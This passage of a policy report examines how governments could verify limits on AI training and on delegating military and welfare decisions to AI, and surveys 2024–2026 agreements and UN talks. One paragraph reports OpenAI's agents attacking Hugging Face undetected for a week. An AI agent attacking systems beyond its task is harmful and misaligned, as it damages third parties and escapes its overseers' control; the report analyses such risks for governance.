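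Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking their jobs and placing auditors in some organisations. This may be feasible, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. This enforcement would also give governments new powers to watch scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that a company or state that controlled a superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom, but only readers who expect somebody to build one soon will find this persuasive.

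Ansari reports broader objections to limits on computing power. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the link between computing and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for fixed thresholds to work. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks such limits would require total government control over networks of computers, which he considers unrealistic at best. Developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on computers spread across continents. These models are small, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest data centres. If it can, monitoring data centres will no longer be a reliable way to detect the training of large models.

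The draft treaty is also flawed because the United States or China could block an investigation of suspected cheating at its own sites. A special inspection would need the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, and at first those two countries would be the only members. The chemical weapons ban, the model for these inspections, does not give an accused state that power. The two governments would keep spying on each other, so a blocked inspection would at least arouse suspicion.

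Scher and colleagues concede that no political will for such a treaty exists, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust.

### Checking where AI is used

A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and it needs far fewer chips to run than to train. DeepSeek-V3, for example, takes up roughly 700 gigabytes and fits in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s. An army could therefore run it in a command post on a cluster small enough to escape the draft treaty's monitoring. The software that guides a drone can be smaller still and run on a chip inside the drone.

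Inspectors have a better chance of verifying limits on services that reach millions of people, because these need large data centres. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows a company to deploy a powerful model widely only after testing its risks. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company runs the same model it tested. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a protected area of the chip, where only code that both sides have approved can run and neither side sees the other's secrets.

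To monitor every copy of a model, inspectors would first have to make sure that no copy leaves a guarded data centre, which is no longer possible for models that people have already downloaded. Ansari finds that tools for governing AI in use, rather than in training, are "almost entirely absent" from the literature.

Scher and Thiergart also propose restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. They could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not take part efficiently in a large training run. An inspector could check the cables to confirm that the chips were running models rather than training large ones, but could not tell from the cables whether a model was writing letters or choosing targets.

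Scher and Thiergart also suggest that developers could train AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements, which comes closer to a limit on delegation. A model might, for example, decline to order a launch without a person's confirmation. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research. But an army could replace or retrain the model, and Ansari notes that such retraining typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used to train the original.

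### The same weapon, with and without a person

The 1987 treaty that banned medium-range nuclear missiles posed a similar problem for inspectors. The Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons, which worked because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. They argue that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI that would reveal harmful behaviour in advance.

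A human approver is even harder to detect than a different warhead, because a weapon that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. An inspector could ask for a demonstration, but that wouldn't prove the weapon will wait when it is used in combat. She could read the software, but the army could load another version after she left. Offices are hard to inspect for the same reason. A welfare office where caseworkers weigh every claim has the same desks, payroll and signatures as one where they approve whatever the AI recommends.

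The technical layers that Baker and colleagues describe help little here, because a chip that ranks a hundred targets performs the same calculations whether an officer then spends ten minutes reviewing each one or no time at all. Inspectors therefore need evidence about what the officers do.

### Counting the reviewers

The simplest check is whether an organisation has enough people to make the decisions it claims they make. Suppose a command centre or a welfare office takes 1,000 decisions a day, and each needs ten minutes of proper review. That is about 167 hours of work a day, which would take 21 people reviewing for eight hours each, or 24 people reviewing for seven. In general, the number of reviewers needed is *D* × *t* / (60 × *H*), where *D* is the number of decisions a day, *t* is the minutes of review each decision needs and *H* is the hours each reviewer spends reviewing a day.

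| Reviewers on eight-hour shifts | Time for each of 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| 21 | About 10 minutes |
| 10 | 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| 3 | 86 seconds |
| 1 | 29 seconds |

If the organisation has only three reviewers, it can't be giving each decision ten minutes. An inspector can establish this from a staff list and a count of decisions, without seeing any files or software. But having enough reviewers doesn't prove that they review decisions properly, because an organisation with 21 reviewers may still tell them to approve everything. Checking whether they judge well requires planted errors or similar tests.

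An organisation could also misreport how many decisions it makes. Three people who spend ten minutes on each case can handle 144 in an eight-hour day, so an army with three reviewers might claim to make no more than that. Outsiders can sometimes disprove such a claim by counting results, such as craters in satellite pictures or letters to welfare claimants. The army might instead count approving a list of 50 targets as one decision. An agreement would therefore have to define a decision as one target or one claimant. It would also have to set a minimum review time for each kind of target or claim, since ten minutes may be more than enough for an empty radar site but far too short for an apartment block.

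An army that makes only 48 such decisions a day in peacetime needs one reviewer, and an inspector will find nothing wrong. If war raises the number to 1,000, the army will need 20 more reviewers at once, so the inspector should ask whether it has trained them. An army that has bought software for 1,000 decisions a day but trained one reviewer evidently doesn't plan to let people decide in a war.

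Armies could demonstrate this capacity without revealing real operations. Fujimoto and Benz recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce mistrust between states through openness without requiring them to agree to limits. Under a 1986 agreement, NATO and Soviet-bloc countries invited each other's observers to large military exercises. Observers could similarly watch and time officers as they handle 1,000 invented targets. The officers would be on their best behaviour, but the hours in a day would still limit how many targets they could handle.

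Reviewers could also report violations, since someone who has to approve everything knows that her review is a sham. If each reviewer had a 5% chance of reporting this in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 66% with 21 reviewers and 14% with three. An army that removes its reviewers altogether leaves fewer people to report what it is doing, though the dismissed reviewers would know that the reviews had stopped.

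The draft treaty of 2025 would encourage whistleblowers by offering them and their families asylum and cancelling any contract that forbids them to speak. It would not pay them, because governments might object to payments as bribes to their citizens. Extending these protections to soldiers would be harder, since most armies would treat a report to a foreign inspector as treason.

### Signed records

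A digitally signed record of each approval could provide more detailed evidence. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. If every officer kept her key on a personal card, the system could attach her signature to each approval, along with the time and the software version. Any later change to the record would invalidate the signature. The EU's AI Act sets a simpler requirement for systems that identify people at a distance. Their logs must name the people who verified each match.

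Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of reading them all. If 5% of attacks had no valid approval, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Sampling would reveal carelessness and unauthorised shortcuts, but it would not stop a government from deliberately giving the officers' keys to the software. Even a fingerprint reader would show only that an officer was present, not that she considered the decision.

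A government could also leave attacks out of the record. Inspectors could look for omissions by counting ammunition. If a unit started with 200 missiles, received 50 and has 180 left, it should have records for 70 missiles that it fired, lost or gave away. This wouldn't work for cyberattacks, which don't use up anything an inspector can count.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because an enemy could use the records in a war. An army could avoid disclosing them immediately by using a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but the hash doesn't reveal what a detailed file contains. The army could give its rivals one hash a day for all its records. If a disputed attack later led to an inquiry, the army would open the record of that attack, and the inquiry could use the hash to check that nobody had rewritten it.

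Such a system would be most useful after an accident or a war. It could not warn a rival during the fighting that software had taken over. The army might also refuse to open the record, although the other parties could agree to treat a refusal as evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that this is how nuclear inspections work.

### Leaving the agreement, or breaking it in wartime

A limit that states can verify in peacetime may still collapse when one of them leaves. The draft treaty would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. The other parties could still attack its data centres if it then tried to build superintelligence. A government that believes its survival depends on AI would be very unlikely to give up its chips before leaving, so the withdrawal clause would mainly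 give the others a year's warning and a reason to act if the country kept the chips.

Scher and colleagues also consider whether their treaty leaves too many chips in existence, since a country that broke the rules could start training at once. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against dismantling them to preserve the benefits of existing AI, but would allow a cap on annual chip production.

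None of the treaties Finke surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement, sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. For AI, he recommends a five-year limit on training, during which a new organisation would work out when states could safely relax it. If they couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A fixed date is easy to verify, but Finke warns that developers could spend the five years preparing to race as soon as the limit expired.

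Finke suggests four months' notice of withdrawal, much shorter than the draft treaty's 12, because he wants members to be free to respond to an outsider. Scher and colleagues are more worried about a member that leaves to race. Neither notice period would restrain an army that, without warning, stopped requiring human approval.

A clause in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons fits that problem better. As Finke explains, a member at war when it tries to leave remains bound until the war is over. A similar clause could cover the time when an army has most reason to let software decide. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, so nobody has tested the clause on a government with much to gain by leaving. An army losing a war would probably ignore such a clause, perhaps in secret.

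States could instead make human approval slower to remove. They could route a weapon's order to fire through a switch that only a person can operate and software can't bypass. Inspectors could examine the switch in peacetime. If a team of technicians needed a day to rewire one launcher, an army with 400 launchers and 20 teams would need 20 days to convert them all, and rivals might notice the work. However, the inspectors would have to see how the weapons are wired, and the army could build new ones without the switch. Such a switch would suit nuclear launchers, which are few, better than weapons that have to fire within seconds.

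## What have governments agreed so far?

By 4 December 2026, governments had made only a few commitments about which decisions should stay with people, and most were political promises that nobody checks. No government has agreed to fit its launchers with such a switch, or to let a rival inspect how its officers approve attacks.

| Commitment | Who accepted it | Legal force | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
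| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | United States and China | Political promise | None |
| Channel for reporting AI incidents, September 2026 | United States and China | Political promise | None |
| No autonomous AI in "major military actions", November 2026 | United States and China, according to the United States | Spoken, with no published text | None |
| Work on rules for autonomous weapons by 2028 | 128 countries | A mandate for talks | Undecided |
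| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Countries that ratify it | Binding treaty | Members' own reports and national oversight bodies |
| Declarations on military AI, since 2023 | Dozens of countries, but neither the United States nor China in 2026 | None | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | None | Outside auditors |

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

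When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023, Xi seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI. Their officials followed up in Geneva in 2024, but the talks went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

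Biden and Xi jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, but the leaders signed nothing and set up no way to check compliance.

According to the Los Angeles Times, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The official wording is much narrower. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so AI could still detect incoming missiles, judge whether an alarm is real and recommend a response. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a president would have minutes to decide, with little to go on except the software's output and no way to examine the basis for it.

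An earlier promise, made by the United States, Britain and France in 2022, dealt with this problem better. They pledged to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise also covers the warning that reaches the president. Four of the nine nuclear-armed countries have now made at least one of the two promises. Russia, which inherited the Soviet dead-hand system, has made neither.

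In December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The declaration carries no penalty, but a later administration would need Congress to repeal it, unlike an internal directive.

The United States has been less willing to accept such principles from the United Nations. In November 2025, large majorities in a General Assembly committee approved two resolutions on the military use of AI, but the United States and Russia opposed them (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). One covered AI in nuclear command systems. The United States may still oppose letting machines launch missiles, because a government can accept that principle while refusing to let other countries examine how it commands its weapons. Other countries must then rely on its word.

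### A hotline for AI accidents

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks with China, according to Sullivan. It changed course in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel.

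Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to create a channel for handling AI incidents, and both governments announced that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to keep talking, in what the American side calls the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, not only systems that surpass people.

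The September announcement left most of the practical questions open. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that three things would have to come first:

1. Each country requires its AI companies to report serious incidents to the government.
2. The two governments agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.
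3. Each appoints technical staff to run the channel.

Triolo expects that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, would set the threshold at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce many embarrassing reports, while a high one might delay a warning until the damage was done.

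A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, but according to the company's incident report, OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents had probably done it. If the target had been a Chinese power station, Beijing might have spent that week assuming the US government was responsible. The channel could still have helped, because American officials could at least have used it to deny ordering the attack.

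A hotline could make delegation less dangerous by reducing *h*, the harm each side's system does to both in the two-state model, but it doesn't limit delegation. Both countries could hand every military decision to AI and still use the hotline to report accidents. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

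### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The leaders met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on a limit to what AI may decide in war. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reproduces his words, which contain three versions of the limit:

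- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These rules differ in scope. The first covers every military decision. Read literally, it would forbid a ship's automatic missile defences, which the Pentagon's own weapons directive treats leniently. The second and third cover only major actions, and the third may cover only their start. The narrower reading is more likely, because the second and third would be unnecessary if the first applied literally.

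VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The White House did not respond when Frudd (2026, *Bessent*) asked for more detail. Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes". More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

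The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This was Xi's proposal, not an agreement between the two men, and it doesn't single out military decisions. It is consistent with Bessent's version but doesn't confirm it. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the same commitment, so each could later hold the other to it.

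Bessent's wording leaves at least four questions unanswered:

- **What makes an action major?** The number of weapons, the number of people killed and the risk of a wider war would each give a different answer. Destroying one early-warning satellite might kill nobody and still start a nuclear war.
- **Do small actions add up?** An army could let software order a thousand drone strikes, none of which is major by itself.
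- **What does "involved" require?** It could mean a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or perhaps only someone who switched the system on.
- **When must the person be involved?** A rule about launching an operation may say nothing about what happens afterwards.

The last question could matter most. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage. If a general had ordered that campaign and software had then chosen and attacked every target, a human would still have been involved in launching it.

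Bessent argued that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but that the United States must stay ahead in AI. The first claim is probably right for the launch of a large operation, because commanders plan such operations over days or weeks and a rival gains almost nothing by leaving the order to software. But an agreement in which neither side gives anything up does little to restrain them where speed matters. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that, unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

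The understanding has not changed American law either. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and skills in the armed forces, but Frudd reports that Congress had passed neither. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same summit Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. Global rules would be the obvious way to extend the commitment to other countries.

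Even so, the understanding could be useful. The two strongest military powers have at least not contradicted each other on a principle that neither had accepted for conventional war, and their diplomats can now try to put it in writing. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The experts' text on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed text, from a binding treaty to a declaration, so governments could discuss the content of rules without first deciding whether to be bound by them. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains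 that the Dutch chair then drafted the elements and revised them from one session to the next.

Support for moving on to negotiations grew from 42 countries in September 2025, when Brazil said on their behalf that the draft was a good enough basis, to more than 70 a year later. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The text is not binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the experts' report as heavily watered down, though he works for a group that campaigns for a treaty.

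Agreeing on a definition was still progress, because governments had long used the same words for different weapons. The usual definition covers weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention in those two steps. If an officer spends 20 seconds approving each target that software has chosen, a person has intervened, so the weapon falls outside the definition. A treaty based on this definition could ban machines that fire by themselves without affecting a system like Lavender, as Israeli officers described it.

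### How did governments vote?

On 29 October 2026, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that 163 countries voted in favour, five voted against and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

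The resolution went further than the previous year's by asking for negotiations. The UN General Assembly adopted the earlier one, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions. That resolution only asked members of the weapons convention to finish the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations". Asking for negotiations therefore lost hardly any support. Neither resolution is binding.

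Press reports disagree about who opposes binding rules. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel. Antena 3 adds Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which it says prefer a non-binding agreement, but it also lists NATO countries in general among those open to a new protocol. Five countries voted against the October resolution, and none of those six was among them. Both reports may still be right, because the resolution, as the Red Cross describes it, called for an "instrument", and a government could vote for that and later argue that it shouldn't be binding.

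China's position is also unclear. It abstained in October, but Antena 3 lists it among the countries that expressed support for a protocol, or openness to one, in Geneva three weeks later. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted by Excélsior, calls this calculated ambiguity, since China says it favours binding rules once "conditions have matured". This lets China appear cooperative while the United States and Russia prevent a treaty that might also restrict the Chinese army.

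### Five days in Geneva

The 128 members of the weapons convention met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules. In October, the United States had suggested a much weaker five-year process leading to a non-binding text.

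Because the convention's members decide by consensus, the majority could only keep offering concessions. Løvold, who reported from the conference, describes how the draft changed:

| Time | What the draft asked countries to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or perhaps only "consider and formulate", a protocol or some other instrument |
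| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate" or any mention of prohibitions. It had also blocked the agenda on the first day, forcing some formal meetings to be cancelled. Løvold also blames the United States. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian said that the Russians obstructed the talks deliberately, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. The two accounts differ mainly about motive, since the United States also resisted a binding treaty. Its delegation told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons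 that same week.

The government experts will continue working in 2027 and 2028, and will then recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and on those that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest.

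Russia largely got what it wanted, as Løvold argues. He says the same of the United States, but it wanted five years and a non-binding text, and got two years and a text whose status is undecided. The choice of verb also matters less than the night's arguments suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, on Russia's initiative, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a binding treaty. But its mandate named a convention as the goal, whereas the Geneva mandate names only an instrument. Any one of the 128 members can still stop that instrument from becoming binding.

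A treaty made elsewhere would avoid the veto, as the ban on cluster munitions did. Anews notes that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. If the United States, Russia and China stayed out again, the treaty would do little to prevent an accidental war between them. It could still bind many of the countries that make, buy or host such weapons, and make using them more embarrassing for everyone else. Governments have to choose between strict rules for countries that mostly want them already and weak rules that the great powers might accept.

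### A treaty on civilian decisions

The most binding of these commitments is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which concerns civilian decisions. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. The first signatories included the EU, Britain, the United States and Israel. The convention takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it binds only the signatories that ratify it.

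The convention requires members to ensure that people whose rights an AI system significantly affects can get enough information to contest a decision, and can complain to an authority. It does not reserve any decision for people. The requirements cover decisions that AI makes and those it "substantially" informs, so a country that followed the convention couldn't easily exempt a credit score on the grounds that it only helps prepare a decision, as SCHUFA argued. Members must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but they may conclude that none do.

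The convention's obligations are strictest for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Each government chooses how to address the risks from other companies, which leaves it free to do little about banks or employers. The convention does not cover defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Members report to one another on what they have done and must have national bodies to oversee compliance, but there are no international inspections.

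A wider agreement on civilian AI seems distant. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), 79 countries voted for it, 57 voted against and 47 abstained, after objections from the United States and the EU. Fewer than half the UN's members therefore supported a text about where to hold discussions. A month earlier, 163 countries had supported negotiations on autonomous weapons, perhaps because most governments have no such weapons to give up, while nearly all hope to profit from civilian AI.

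### Voluntary promises by armies and companies

Since 2023, governments have also held summits on the responsible use of AI in the military. At the first, in The Hague, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed document that included human control over nuclear decisions, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

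None of these documents is binding, so the fall in the number of governments endorsing them is more informative than the texts. Governments apparently became less willing to make even an unenforceable promise as the weapons got closer to use. The United States sponsored a separate declaration on military AI in 2023, which more than 50 countries joined. An early version included human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version did not.

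On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

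The accord could matter for delegation because auditors would look inside the companies that have handed most work to AI agents. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, such as one that only a person may approve a model's release. But the reported commitments don't require companies to adopt such a rule, and they don't bind Chinese or European competitors. A company that found human approval too slow could change its rules and still pass the next audit.

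### Would a crisis break the deadlock?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), written for the London research institute Chatham House, that governments may agree on serious limits only after something goes badly wrong. They attribute the deadlock to incentives rather than a lack of good ideas. The United States hosts most of the leading AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from an international agreement. China won't let outsiders examine its models or how it trains them. Other countries fear losing access to the technology, and international organisations have neither the power nor the technical knowledge to insist.

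A crisis could change these calculations. Wilkinson and colleagues give the examples of an AI failure that freezes financial markets and an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target and starts a conflict. Afterwards, doing nothing would look worse than cooperating, leaders would have to act within days, and governments would find it harder to defend a veto.

History gives the argument some support. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986 led governments to adopt a convention that September requiring countries to report nuclear accidents to one another. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international rules for banks and a new body, the Financial Stability Board, to coordinate regulators. In both cases, governments built on existing institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency hosted the talks after Chernobyl, and the new board grew out of an older forum. But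 Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning that a crisis doesn't guarantee cooperation.

They therefore recommend preparing in advance:

- Diplomats should draft treaty texts that governments can adopt quickly, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks.
- Governments should give their AI safety institutes the authority and money to respond to a crisis, and decide beforehand what would trigger emergency powers.
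- Engineers should develop ways to shut down a model or stop failures from spreading.
- Governments should set up private channels between officials and between experts, and companies should share more of what they know about failures.

Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a crisis is dangerous. They don't consider crises desirable, and they warn that hurried rules may be badly designed and imposed on countries that had no part in writing them. Governments may also misjudge what happened. Everyone knew which reactor had exploded at Chernobyl, but if an autonomous weapon sank a ship, the weapon's owner might blame a human error or the enemy, and the owner would hold the record of who approved the attack.

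A crisis could also lead governments to hand more decisions to AI. A country that lost a ship because its officers responded too slowly would probably do so. Chernobyl didn't create a similar temptation, because no government could gain an advantage over its rivals by running less safe reactors. A financial crash caused by AI would be more likely than a military defeat to lead to limits, because banks and governments everywhere would lose from it.

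In 2026, the attack on Hugging Face and the alarm over Mythos were shocks that fell short of catastrophe. The September summit that year produced a hotline but no limit. This is only a small test, but it fits the claim that governments do more when they are frightened, and it shows that they can agree on something modest without a disaster. Nobody knows how large a shock they would need before accepting inspections, and a shock that large might kill many people.

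Preparation would be worthwhile even if the crisis never came. Liao points out that governments still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and experts from rival countries could work on these together without revealing secrets. Negotiators could also decide in advance what counts as a "major" military action, which would be very hard to do in the first hours after a machine had attacked the wrong target.
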